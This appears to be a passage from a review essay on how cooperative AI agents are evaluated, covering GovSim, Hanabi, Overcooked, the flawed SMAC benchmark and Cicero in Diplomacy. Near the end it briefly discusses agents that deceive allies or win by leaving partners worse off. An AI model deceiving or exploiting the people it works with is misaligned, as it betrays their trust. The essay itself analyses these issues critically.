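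The reason may be that one large catch lowers the sustainable limit for everyone. Suppose the newcomer takes 20 tons in the first month, before anyone has talked, and the others take 10 each. The remaining 40 tons double to 80, so the group can now take only 40 tons a month, or 8 each. If everyone keeps to 10, the stock falls to 60, then to 20, and runs out in the fourth month. This fits the study's figures, though there were only a few runs of each model: 69 percent of catches in the GPT-4-turbo groups exceeded the sustainable limit, compared with 6 percent in the DeepSeek groups. The two models would have scored the same on a test of restraint among identical partners. The difference seems to have been whether they cut back far enough after someone else's mistake.

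A group can also fail when its members have the skill they need. In Rehm's harshest scenario, each agent needs 7 tons a month, and the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28, enough for four of the five. The agents readily wrote laws to make the group smaller. But of the 118 bills where voters could see who would be removed, 91 would have removed at least two members, and only one of those passed. Under majority voting, only one run in 40 reached the end without anyone starving. Tilli's list includes the ability to identify new institutions and the tendency to "propose or support" them. These agents were good at proposing laws but bad at supporting them, so a test that combined the two would have missed why they failed.

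Tilli recognizes that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, and would keep simulations for checking predictions. Researchers would measure agents' properties, predict how a group of them would fare, and then run the simulation. If DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo had the same measured properties but fared differently with the same newcomer, the researchers would know they had missed something. Checking predictions is a more modest role for simulations than ranking agents, but it means property tests can't fully replace whole scenarios.

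### How well specified is "normative competence"?

Tilli also acknowledges that the approach may depend heavily on how researchers define each property, and a bad definition might make earlier work obsolete. This risk varies by property. A Pareto improvement has a standard definition (a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off), so researchers can check for one wherever they know what each party wants. Normative competence is much vaguer. Tilli describes it as the capacity to perceive and reason about existing social norms and normative systems.

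One way to test it in Nova Scotia would be to ask an agent how the Sipekne'katik First Nation and the commercial fishers would each judge a boat that sets traps outside the commercial season. Members of each group could then mark the answers about their own group. This is easier to specify than a good outcome for the whole fishery, because the researchers wouldn't have to decide who was right. They would still have to decide whom to ask, which was already a problem for the government's representative. They would also find the agent's reasoning about each side's norms much harder to mark than its description of them, because the two sides disagree about what follows from the treaties.

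Normative compliance, the tendency to follow norms, is easy to test when the researcher supplies the norm. Rehm told some voters that removing a member required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The law they were voting on met none of these conditions, and support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive lowered support by only 10 points. In Nova Scotia, a researcher who supplied the norm would be taking a side, as would a Concordia designer who labelled strategies.

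## Does success in clean environments carry over to human partners?

People who favour clean environments expect at least some of what agents learn there to be useful to people, but those who favour social settings doubt it. Most of the evidence comes from Hanabi and Overcooked, two common-interest games, so conflicting interests can't be the cause when an agent and a person do badly together.

### How self-play produces private conventions

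Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Each card has one of five colours and a number from 1 to 5. The team must play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, and it scores a point for each card it plays correctly, up to a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint tells a partner which of their cards have a particular colour or number, and it uses up one of eight tokens. A team that plays three wrong cards loses the game and, under the stricter scoring that some researchers use, all its points.

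Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, describes a common convention among people: a hint that singles out one card usually means that the partner can play it. An agent that has trained only with its copy may use a different code. Suppose a person's only red card is a 4, and the team hasn't played any red cards yet. The agent hints "red", which it and its copy have come to use as a signal to discard the oldest card. Its copy would do so, but the person plays the red 4, as many people would, and the team loses one of its three lives.

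Such codes develop because the reward is the same whether "red" or "blue" means "discard", so chance decides which one the copies settle on. Once they have settled, neither can gain by changing alone. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that in self-play, a program has to try something new when an opponent in a zero-sum game finds a weakness, but has no reason to explore when a copy cooperates with it perfectly.

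Researchers measure the problem through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found that combinations of different learning agents scored only slightly above zero.

One remedy is other-play, which relabels the colours differently for each player during training so that no code can depend on a particular colour. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of other-play with a simple game. Two players look at five cards, spend seven rounds pointing at them, and then each secretly pick one, scoring only if they pick the same card. Self-play agents reliably matched their copies but did no better than chance, one in five, with agents from other runs. Other-play agents did no better than chance even with their copies, because they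 had learned to treat all the cards alike. The researchers then let each agent see where its partner was directing its attention, and trained it to attend to the same card. This gave agents from different runs a way to form a convention during the game, and they matched 82 percent of the time.

### The first experiments with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a test from the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and work together to make and serve soup. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves did well with those copies but considerably worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play were better partners for people.

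In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) later tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in the simplest kitchen, if a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, even though it had every skill it needed to carry on making soup.

Two years after the Overcooked study, a group at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory paired people with two Hanabi partners. One had learned through other-play, and the other, SmartBot, followed hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The teams scored about the same, but people preferred the rule-based partner. These agents are now outdated, but the experiments revealed two separate problems. An agent that scores well with a copy of itself may score poorly with a person, and people may not want to play with an agent again even if they scored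 well together.

### Agents that beat human experts as partners

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, began with about 240,000 Hanabi games that people had played online. They trained a model to imitate these people, used search to produce stronger versions of it, and then trained an agent to play well with those versions. To stop the agent from inventing its own codes, they had it choose the move *a* with the highest value of

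*Q*(*a*) + λ log *p*(*a*),

where *Q*(*a*) is the score it expects after that move, *p*(*a*) is the imitation model's estimate of how likely a person would be to make it, and λ determines how much this likelihood counts. They set λ to 0.1. Suppose one move has an expected score of 20 and people make it half the time, while another has an expected score of 20.2 but people make it only 1 percent of the time. The totals are 19.93 and 19.74, so the agent gives up a fifth of a point to do something its partner will recognize.

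The researchers recruited 56 testers, from newcomers to experts, and matched each with three unfamiliar partners in random order. One was this agent, one was a simpler agent that had trained with a plain imitation of people, and one was a human expert with more than 500 hours of play. The agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't give them away. The average scores were:

| Testers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With the main agent |
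| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The overall lead over human experts is less secure than it looks. Each average in the top row has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the main agent's lead of 2.6 points is less than one and a half standard errors if one treats the results as independent. (The same testers played with all three partners, so a paired comparison might be more precise.)

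Human experts were excellent partners for one another but poor partners for beginners. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts follow a few well-known sets of conventions, which other experts can easily identify. Their agents had learned from a website with a wider range of players, where the average score was 15.9. So whether an agent is as good a partner as a human depends on the skill of both the human it is compared with and the player who needs a partner.

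Other learned agents have also done well with people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2023 study of Overcooked with 25 people, one agent that had learned several different conventions beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner. The published comparison covers only one kitchen. Kantack won a Hanabi contest in 2021 with an agent trained alongside a model of Kantack's play that was based on only 376 decisions. The agent averaged 16.5 points with 21 people it had never played with.

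### What people think of their partners

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, studied preferences again, with 241 people and eight Hanabi agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents were their partners. They rated each partner on statements about teamwork, trust and predictability, giving it a total score between 0 and 35.

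Agents trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. The first version treats a hint as literal information and ignores the partner's reasons for giving it. The second version assumes that its partner plays like the first, the third assumes a partner like the second, and so on. Any conventions that develop are therefore based on the literal meaning of hints, so separate training runs tend to arrive at compatible ones. The fourth version, which was trained without human games, averaged 24.2 points with a copy of itself and 23.9 with agents from other runs.

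This is good evidence that people don't simply dislike learned partners. The 2021 preference also looks less stable, because SmartBot and the other-play agent received similar ratings this time.

A team's score still explained little of the variation in ratings, even though participants earned an extra dollar for each point they averaged and so had a reason to value a high-scoring partner. The correlation between a team's score and its rating was only 0.35. When Siu and colleagues excluded an agent that moved at random, it fell to 0.20, which means the score accounted for about 4 percent of the variation.

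Visible blunders seemed to matter more. Participants could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. In 43 percent of the cases where they marked a card the agent had played, the agent had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that a partner's rating drops by 9 points for each percentage point increase in how often it discards a card it should know is playable. But every agent except the random one did this at most half a percent of the time, so a one-point increase is larger than any difference observed among them. With only eight agents, one unusual agent could also change such correlations considerably.

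A newer study seems to offer only limited support for the older, more pessimistic view. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. On a six-point scale of cooperativity, the students rated the person 4.1 on average, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. However, the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and Attig and colleagues expected it to be hard to predict because agents of this kind usually play badly with other partners. Its low rating is therefore evidence about training with a single partner, and only weak evidence about the best learned agents. The students also found out whether their partner was human before rating it, which may have affected the small gap between the person and the rule-based agent.

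### What Overcooked was testing

An agent can fail with a stranger even if there is no convention to disagree about. Gessler and colleagues describe a game where Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, and each lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always work out the answer from the bulb. But self-play agents learned to use particular buttons, so a Bob from one run had never seen the bulbs lit by an Alice from another run, and guessed badly. When the researchers trained Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he guessed correctly with every partner.

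They suspected the same thing was happening in Overcooked. To check, they trained ten agents separately in each of the five standard kitchens, first in the ordinary way and then with extra starting positions. They took these positions from games between different agents, but each agent still trained only with a copy of itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention. The table gives the agents' average scores with their own copies and with agents from other runs.

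| Kitchen | Copy, ordinary training | Others, ordinary training | Copy, extra positions | Others, extra positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Counter Circuit, a pair of strangers improved from about three soups to seven. Two of the kitchens hardly tested coordination with strangers, since ordinary agents already did as well with others as with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures came from unfamiliar situations and that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. That seems right for three or four of the kitchens. But a gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring, where incompatible habits may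 still have mattered. The extra positions came from games among the agents that would later meet in the test, so this method is good for diagnosing the problem but not for preparing an agent to work with a person.

In their replacement, OvercookedV2, cooks see only part of the kitchen, the required recipe varies, and in some kitchens only one cook can see the recipe. (Researchers had already made StarCraft tests less predictable for similar reasons.) In one kitchen, the informed cook can press a button that shows the other cook the recipe, but pressing it loses points. Self-play agents avoid this penalty by inventing a signal, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 with agents from other training runs. Scores can be negative because wrong dishes lose points. Training from extra starting positions raised the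 average with agents from other runs only to −17.

Even here, some failures have a more mundane cause. In another of the new kitchens, the uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot. Gessler and colleagues reported that other-play agents averaged 47 points there with agents from other runs. Benintendi and colleagues got 117 from other-play after centring each agent's view on the agent itself, which made it harder to develop habits tied to fixed places in the kitchen. Adding their attention signal raised the score to 132. All these partners were programs, and Benintendi and colleagues leave open whether people would find the signal useful.

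### Models that stand in for people

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat. Hu and colleagues couldn't recruit enough testers to tell their two agents apart. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, offer a substitute in the form of models that play Hanabi like people. They built the models in two steps:

1. They trained models to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from an online community.
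2. They continued training these models through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitation.

The second step was necessary because imitation tends to fail in unfamiliar positions. When the two-player imitation models played with copies of themselves, one lost all its points in 11 percent of games and the other in 18 percent. After the second step, this happened in at most 0.1 percent of games.

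Other researchers can't download the stand-ins for human players. They register an experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the test. They can train on 3,079 human games that Dizdarević and colleagues have released. In the first two-player results, off-belief learning scored highest, with 21.0 points, without using any of those games. An agent trained with a model that imitated those games scored 19.4, other-play 13.9 and ordinary self-play 10.2. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.9 when its prompt described the players' conventions, but it is nearly two years old and played only 100 games, so its score doesn't show how well current models would do.

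With stand-ins for human partners, researchers can repeat a test and get much more precise averages than Hu and colleagues could from 56 testers. Siu and colleagues' participants also rated off-belief learning above other-play, which is some sign that the order of the methods in tests with stand-ins is meaningful.

But the stand-ins represent only one kind of player. All the games use related conventions from one community, and the released two-player games average 23.4 points, with none below 13. These players resemble the experts in Hu and colleagues' study, who did better with other experts than with either agent. So an agent could do well with the stand-ins and still confuse a beginner.

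Making the stand-ins reliable also made them slightly less like people. The two-player models correctly predict 63 percent of people's moves, down 3 and 8 percentage points from before the second step. They give hints about as often as people do, but they don't get annoyed, leave halfway through or learn from one game to the next. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate check is playing with people.

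### Practising in many kitchens

Jha and colleagues tried to produce better partners by varying the training environment instead of the training partner. Their method, cross-environment cooperation, trains an agent with a copy of itself in kitchens that keep changing. The kitchen generator can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts.

Jha and colleagues use a game to explain why training in new kitchens helps agents work with new partners. Two agents must go to different green squares. If the squares never move, a pair can learn that red goes up and blue goes down, which fails when red meets a blue agent that also goes up. If the squares and starting points keep changing, a rule like "red goes up" doesn't work, and the agents have to learn something closer to "take the square that the other one isn't taking", which also works with new partners.

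Eighty people played with the agents, 40 in the Coordination Ring kitchen and 40 in Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agents had never trained in either kitchen, but they scored higher with people than self-play and fictitious co-play agents that had. In fictitious co-play, an agent practises with many self-play agents at different stages of learning. The cross-environment agents scored lower than agents trained with E3T, the best method for training in a single kitchen. In 100 newly generated kitchens, however, the E3T and fictitious co-play agents scored zero even with other programs as partners.

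People again preferred partners that didn't have the highest score. They rated the cross-environment agents best for cooperation, found them the most adaptable and least frustrating, and bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues think keeping out of the way may have lowered these agents' scores, because it also lets a person carry on with a bad plan.

Jha and colleagues believe that the agents learned general norms of cooperation. A simpler explanation is that the agents trained in so many different kitchens that fewer situations were unfamiliar to them, and Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar situations cause most failures in Overcooked. The unseen kitchens also weren't entirely new, because the generator took its walls from the five standard kitchens. Testing the agents with people in kitchens where one cook has to tell the other the recipe would help separate the two explanations.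 The difference may not matter much to someone who only wants an agent that plays Overcooked well with people.

### When people want something else

Even in a cooperative game, the score may leave out what a person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes, in a kitchen that serves both onion and tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions to the pot anyway, which produced a mixed soup worth nothing. Its training partners had varied in skill, but they had all played only to maximise the score.

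The problem is harder when the other players want the agent to lose. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an agent that plays the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation in ordinary language. It combines a language model with a planning program that, like Hu and colleagues' agent, stays close to human play. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Because Diplomacy depends on alliances, many people took this as evidence that Cicero could cooperate and persuade.

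*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports an experiment in which Cicero played about two dozen games with people, and analyses the messages as well as the moves. Cicero won most of the games, though more through strategy than through its messages. The paper concludes that Cicero had not mastered communication or persuasion, which would require a player to keep its words consistent with its actions, to discuss alliances as well as individual moves, and to use conversation to persuade, negotiate and deceive.

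Language models have improved a lot since 2022, so Cicero's weaknesses in conversation are out of date. But its win rate would still be a poor measure of cooperation, because a program can win by choosing better moves than its allies. Mastering everything on the researchers' list wouldn't make an agent a good partner either, since the list includes deception. The winner of a Diplomacy game may have left every ally worse off, much as the winning teams in the Melting Pot contest left the background players worse off.

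### What carries over

In these experiments, an agent's score with a copy of itself was a poor guide to its success with people, and rankings based on those scores weren't much better. Of the eight agents in Siu and colleagues' study, the other-play agent had the second-highest score with a copy of itself and the highest with unfamiliar AI partners, yet people gave it a low rating. Moritz Hardt's finding that rankings of image classifiers hold when the dataset changes therefore doesn't seem to extend to replacing AI partners with human ones.

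Training methods have carried over much better when they address the reason strangers fail to coordinate. Off-belief learning removes arbitrary codes, and training in varied kitchens leaves fewer unfamiliar situations. Both worked with people without using any human data. Researchers developed and compared these methods in clean environments, where they could run millions of games, and it is hard to see how they could have done so with people alone. This is a good reason to stay with such environments, as long as someone eventually tests the results with people.

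Conditions in those tests were favourable because the people knew the rules, accepted the goal and usually played for less than an hour or two. Agents that relied on human conventions also needed records from people similar to their future partners. Hu and colleagues' results for beginners and experts show how much that similarity matters, even within one card game. An agent has no comparable record of settled lobster disputes from which to learn how both the Sipekne'katik First Nation and the commercial fishers would interpret an offer. Studies of people deliberating or bargaining through AI come closer to that situation, but researchers in those studies can no longer assume that everyone wants the same outcome.

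## Do benchmark scores show real progress?

Some of Overcooked's kitchens hardly tested coordination with strangers, and a more popular benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), had a more serious flaw. In SMAC, teams of agents fight small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Researchers introduced it in 2019, and within a few years the best agents won nearly every battle on most of its maps. If clean environments are valuable because they make progress measurable, those scores should be good evidence that agents were learning to cooperate.

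### Winning without looking

SMAC has 14 maps. On each one, every soldier on one side is a separate agent that sees only its surroundings, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. Some maps seem to need elaborate teamwork. In one, six soldiers have to block a narrow corridor so that 24 enemies can't surround them.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether the agents needed to see the battle. They trained "open-loop" agents that observed only which soldier they were and how many time steps had passed, and compared them with ordinary agents, using two popular learning methods, MAPPO and QMIX.

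With MAPPO, the blind agents won as often as the ordinary ones on at least four maps. When the blind agents were slightly outnumbered (8 against 9 or 27 against 30), they did much worse than ordinary agents but still had high win rates. There were only four maps, including the corridor, on which neither method produced a good blind team.

This was possible because SMAC has little randomness. The same soldiers start each battle in the same places, so the same actions lead to almost the same battle. If nothing is random, the best plan for a team is a fixed list of actions, one for each agent at each time step. Finding that list can be hard, and the agents had to discover tactics such as attacking one enemy at a time. But once they had found it, they could repeat it without reacting to their teammates or opponents.

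GovSim's lake has the same weakness when all five agents are copies. An agent that catches 10 tons of fish a month, ignoring the stock and every message, gets a perfect score with four copies of itself but would fail alongside a greedy newcomer.

Ellis and colleagues' agents weren't completely blind. They still received SMAC's list of the actions they could currently take, which reveals whether an enemy is close enough to attack. This may account for some of the wins, but another experiment supports the same conclusion. QMIX learns to estimate how much reward a team can still expect. The researchers trained a new network to reproduce these estimates with all the information about the soldiers hidden. For most of a battle, its error was 5 to 10 percent of the average estimate, not much more than with nothing hidden.

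### Repairing the test

SMACv2, the new version, picks each team's soldiers at random before every battle and varies where they start. It also gives different kinds of soldier different ranges of sight and attack. An agent can no longer know what kind of soldier it will be or where it will stand, so a memorized routine no longer works. Blind agents failed to learn a good strategy on any of the new maps, including those where ordinary agents often won.

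But an agent can react to the battle without needing its teammates. In SMAC, agents see farther than they can shoot and start close to the enemy, so each can usually see what it needs. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it. They recommend hiding that enemy from the other agents for the rest of the battle, even at close range. They also removed the list of available actions. Teams of six fighting five enemies came close to solving some maps when every agent could see all enemies in range. When only the first spotter could see an enemy, they struggled to win even a modest share of battles.

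Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, later audited 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including maps in the style of SMAC and SMACv2. They measured whether one agent's observations and past actions helped predict a teammate's next move, beyond what the teammate already knew. This information helped on 6 of the 9 SMAC-style maps and 2 of the 3 SMACv2-style maps, two-thirds in each case. In Overcooked, it helped in 1 of the 5 original kitchens and 9 of the 11 in OvercookedV2. The Overcooked redesign therefore seems to have done what its designers wanted. The evidence for the StarCraft redesign is weaker, and three maps are too few to say much more.

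Tessera and colleagues also found that giving agents a memory significantly improved their scores in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. Memory might still help in the other 21. One of them is Hanabi, a standard example of a game with hidden information, and Tessera and colleagues think the learning methods they used failed to make good use of memory there. In an earlier position paper, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), members of the same group showed that the same kind of network learned to rely on its observations when the task required it. They blamed benchmark design for agents' brittle habits.

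Researchers can also look at how a team gets its score. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a game in which agents divide up tasks. An agent wastes a turn if it picks the same task as a closer teammate. Teams with almost the same score coordinated in very different ways. When the researchers penalized agents for choosing the same task, the teams' coordination changed but their scores hardly did.

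### Methods that did well only on familiar tests

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), by Rihab Gorsane and colleagues, had also warned that so many researchers were using the same SMAC maps that they might be developing methods that suited those maps and little else. Most papers at leading conferences evaluated their methods on a single benchmark.

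Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues checked this in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) by running 11 methods on tasks without opponents. Four of the methods give agents extra rewards for exploring. Of these, EMC and MASER had done very well on StarCraft, EOI had done well on a football game, and CDS had done well on both. The table compares their average scores with those of two standard methods on a foraging task with five agents, a warehouse task with four robots, and Overcooked's Cramped Room.

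| Method | Foraging | Warehouse | Overcooked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAA2C (standard) | 0.78 | 6.9 | 287 |
| MAPPO (standard) | 0.57 | 17.1 | 280 |
| EOI | 0.03 | 12.1 | 280 |
| EMC | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0 |
| MASER | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0 |
| CDS | 0.00 | 27.4 | 187 |

EOI, EMC and MASER did worse than the standard methods on most of the benchmarks, although MASER was the best of all 11 on one task. CDS was among the best in the warehouse and in a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks. Papadopoulos and colleagues think EMC and MASER failed because they use estimates of future reward to decide what to explore, and those estimates misguide exploration when rewards are rare. EMC took an average of 19 days to train on the warehouse tasks, compared with 9 hours for MAA2C.

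The comparison may be a little unfair to the newer methods, because Papadopoulos and colleagues used the settings that each method's inventors had recommended and didn't tune them extensively for the new tasks. They report that preliminary trials showed no significant differences. But even if careful tuning would make some of these methods competitive, a StarCraft score would have been a poor reason to choose one for these tasks.

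Rankings can change even between two tests that look nearly identical. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares learning methods on two widely used simulations of a one-legged robot hopping forward. Two methods that learn a model of the robot's surroundings did at least as well as a simpler method in the first simulation, but got no reward in the second. The second robot has an extra joint, and its simulation continues after it falls instead of restarting. When the researchers made the first simulation continue too, only one of the two methods had trouble, so this difference couldn't explain most of the gap. Researchers therefore can't assume that rankings in reinforcement learning will be as stable as those Hardt found in image classification.

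### How many runs a ranking needs

A benchmark can test the right skill and still produce a misleading ranking if researchers run it too few times. Chance plays a large part in reinforcement learning, so the same method may produce a good agent on one run and a bad one on the next. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and found that 131 (91 percent) compared methods' performance on benchmarks.

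To find out how many runs a reliable comparison needs, they ran each of eight standard methods about 334,000 times in each of 14 classic environments, which gave them a very good estimate of every method's true average. To simulate studies with fewer runs, they drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sample sizes from 10 to 1,000 and calculated 95 percent confidence intervals, which should miss the true value at most 5 percent of the time. They concluded that researchers shouldn't trust the usual way of calculating these intervals with fewer than 100 runs per method and environment, although many highly cited papers use one, three or five.

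Even reliable intervals may be too wide to show which method is best. With 100 runs and every environment weighted equally, the average interval was about 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores fall between 0 and 1. If two methods scored 0.5 and 0.6, their intervals would overlap, running from about 0.43 to 0.58 and from about 0.53 to 0.68. Finding the best method could take hundreds or thousands of runs unless one was far ahead.

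Testing eight methods in 14 environments, with 100 runs per method in each environment, takes 11,200 runs. If each run took 57 minutes, as one of Al Omari and colleagues' did, a single chip would need about 443 days. A group with 100 chips could finish in less than five days, so fast simulators may make careful rankings practical for well-funded groups, at least in simple games. Jordan and colleagues are more pessimistic because they expect researchers to keep moving to environments that take longer to run.

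Cooperative AI research has the same problem. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, found that papers on multi-agent learning often still omitted any measure of uncertainty. Ellis and colleagues used only three training runs per method in their StarCraft experiments. The small number of runs hardly affects their main finding, since one blind team that keeps winning shows that a map doesn't require sight. It matters more for their observation that QMIX generally did better than MAPPO on the new maps.

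### Racing fruit flies

Jordan and colleagues object to benchmarking mainly because it can show which method did best but not why. They want researchers to do more scientific testing, their term for using controlled experiments to understand how a method works. About 35 percent of the papers in their survey included some.

Jordan and colleagues use the example of a maze of four rooms with two goals. One is 10 steps from the start and worth 5 points, and the other is 17 steps away and worth 10. An agent that finds the nearer goal may never look for the better one, so it needs a reason to explore. They compared giving agents extra reward for rarely tried actions with restarting them in places they had seldom visited. They recorded the scores and also measured how far each agent was from the best achievable results from every position in the maze. Both methods helped agents do better over more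 of the maze, and restarting helped more. But no agent came close to the best results everywhere. The researchers suspect this was partly because the agents kept making equally large adjustments throughout training, and another experiment could test that explanation.

They could measure this only because the maze was tiny and they knew all its rules. Their alternative therefore depends on clean environments at least as much as benchmarking does. Hao and colleagues' experiments on why cooperation breaks down are scientific tests in this sense. So is Ellis and colleagues' use of blind agents, although they were trying to understand the benchmark.

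John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, made a similar complaint about computer chess in *AI as Sport*, a June 1997 book review in *Science*. In 1965 the mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap to keep and breeds quickly. McCarthy thought computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

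McCarthy objected to the fixation on winning chess tournaments, not to chess as a research tool. He praised researchers who had used the game to study intelligence, such as Barbara Liskov, who showed that what chess books teach about winning certain endgames is less a set of instructions than a way to tell which of two positions is better. SMAC fits his comparison of chess to fruit flies well, because researchers kept improving win rates for years before anyone showed how little the agents needed to see.

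### Tests that claim to cover everything

A score is easier to misread when the benchmark is presented as a measure of something very general. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, but its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark for "language understanding" is just as limited, because its designers had to choose a finite set of tasks and often chose convenient ones.

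They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they point out that shared tests became popular in the 1980s for narrow, practical tasks such as speech recognition, where it was fairly clear what a good result would be. By this standard, it is reasonable to say that SMAC measures skill in certain StarCraft battles, but much less reasonable to say that it measures cooperation. The same doubt applies to the Melting Pot contest, which was meant to assess cooperative intelligence but whose winner followed hand-written rules.

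Reviews of language-model benchmarks suggest that unclear claims are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48 percent of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

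Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested construct validity using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and a benchmark for something else should rank them more differently. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often produced quite different rankings. Benchmarks for supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability. Rankings on one well-known test of social bias resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. That test is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a new model.

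A weak correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, since two researchers may mean different but sensible things by "safety". But people who design tests of cooperation could use the same check. GovSim groups tended to last longer when their model was better at calculating the sustainable catch. If GovSim's ranking of models resembled their ranking in arithmetic more than their rankings in other social dilemmas, it would be hard to call GovSim a test of cooperation.

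Tests for teams of language-model agents can have a flaw very like SMAC's. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks used to evaluate such teams. In two of them, GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, 98 percent of the tasks were a single job or a series of steps that mostly had to happen in order, so agents had little to coordinate. Chen and colleagues then built 48 tasks whose parts depend on one another. With each of the two models they tried, three of the four team designs made less progress than a single agent. No system completed more than three tasks.

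### Who would have noticed?

SMAC's critics can fairly say that researchers spent years on the wrong skill. By 2022, more than 600 papers had cited the benchmark, and many prominent ones had relied on it to show that their methods worked. Some of this effort was useful, since MAPPO and QMIX both won often on some of the new StarCraft maps, and MAPPO was one of the most consistent methods in Papadopoulos and colleagues' comparison. But high SMAC scores had made agents look much better at responding to one another than anyone had shown them to be.

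On the other hand, Ellis and colleagues could find the flaw because SMAC was public and repeatable. They took the same maps and learning methods, hid the battle from the agents, and trained them again. Anyone who doubted the result could repeat the experiment. Ellis and colleagues then released a repaired version, which Tessera and colleagues could also question. Such checking is also becoming easier. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), researchers used language models to audit a benchmark that its creators and nine experts had already reviewed several times. The audit found 12 defects that the creators confirmed.

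The defence is a good one, but making a test public doesn't ensure that anyone checks it for flaws. SMAC had been available for about three years before Ellis and colleagues published their results, and researchers who wanted to report a higher score had little reason to ask whether a blind team could match it. Repeating a test also doesn't reveal every kind of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of what it is supposed to measure. SMACv2 requires agents to respond to what happens in the battle, but its StarCraft battles resemble a fishery no more closely than SMAC's did.

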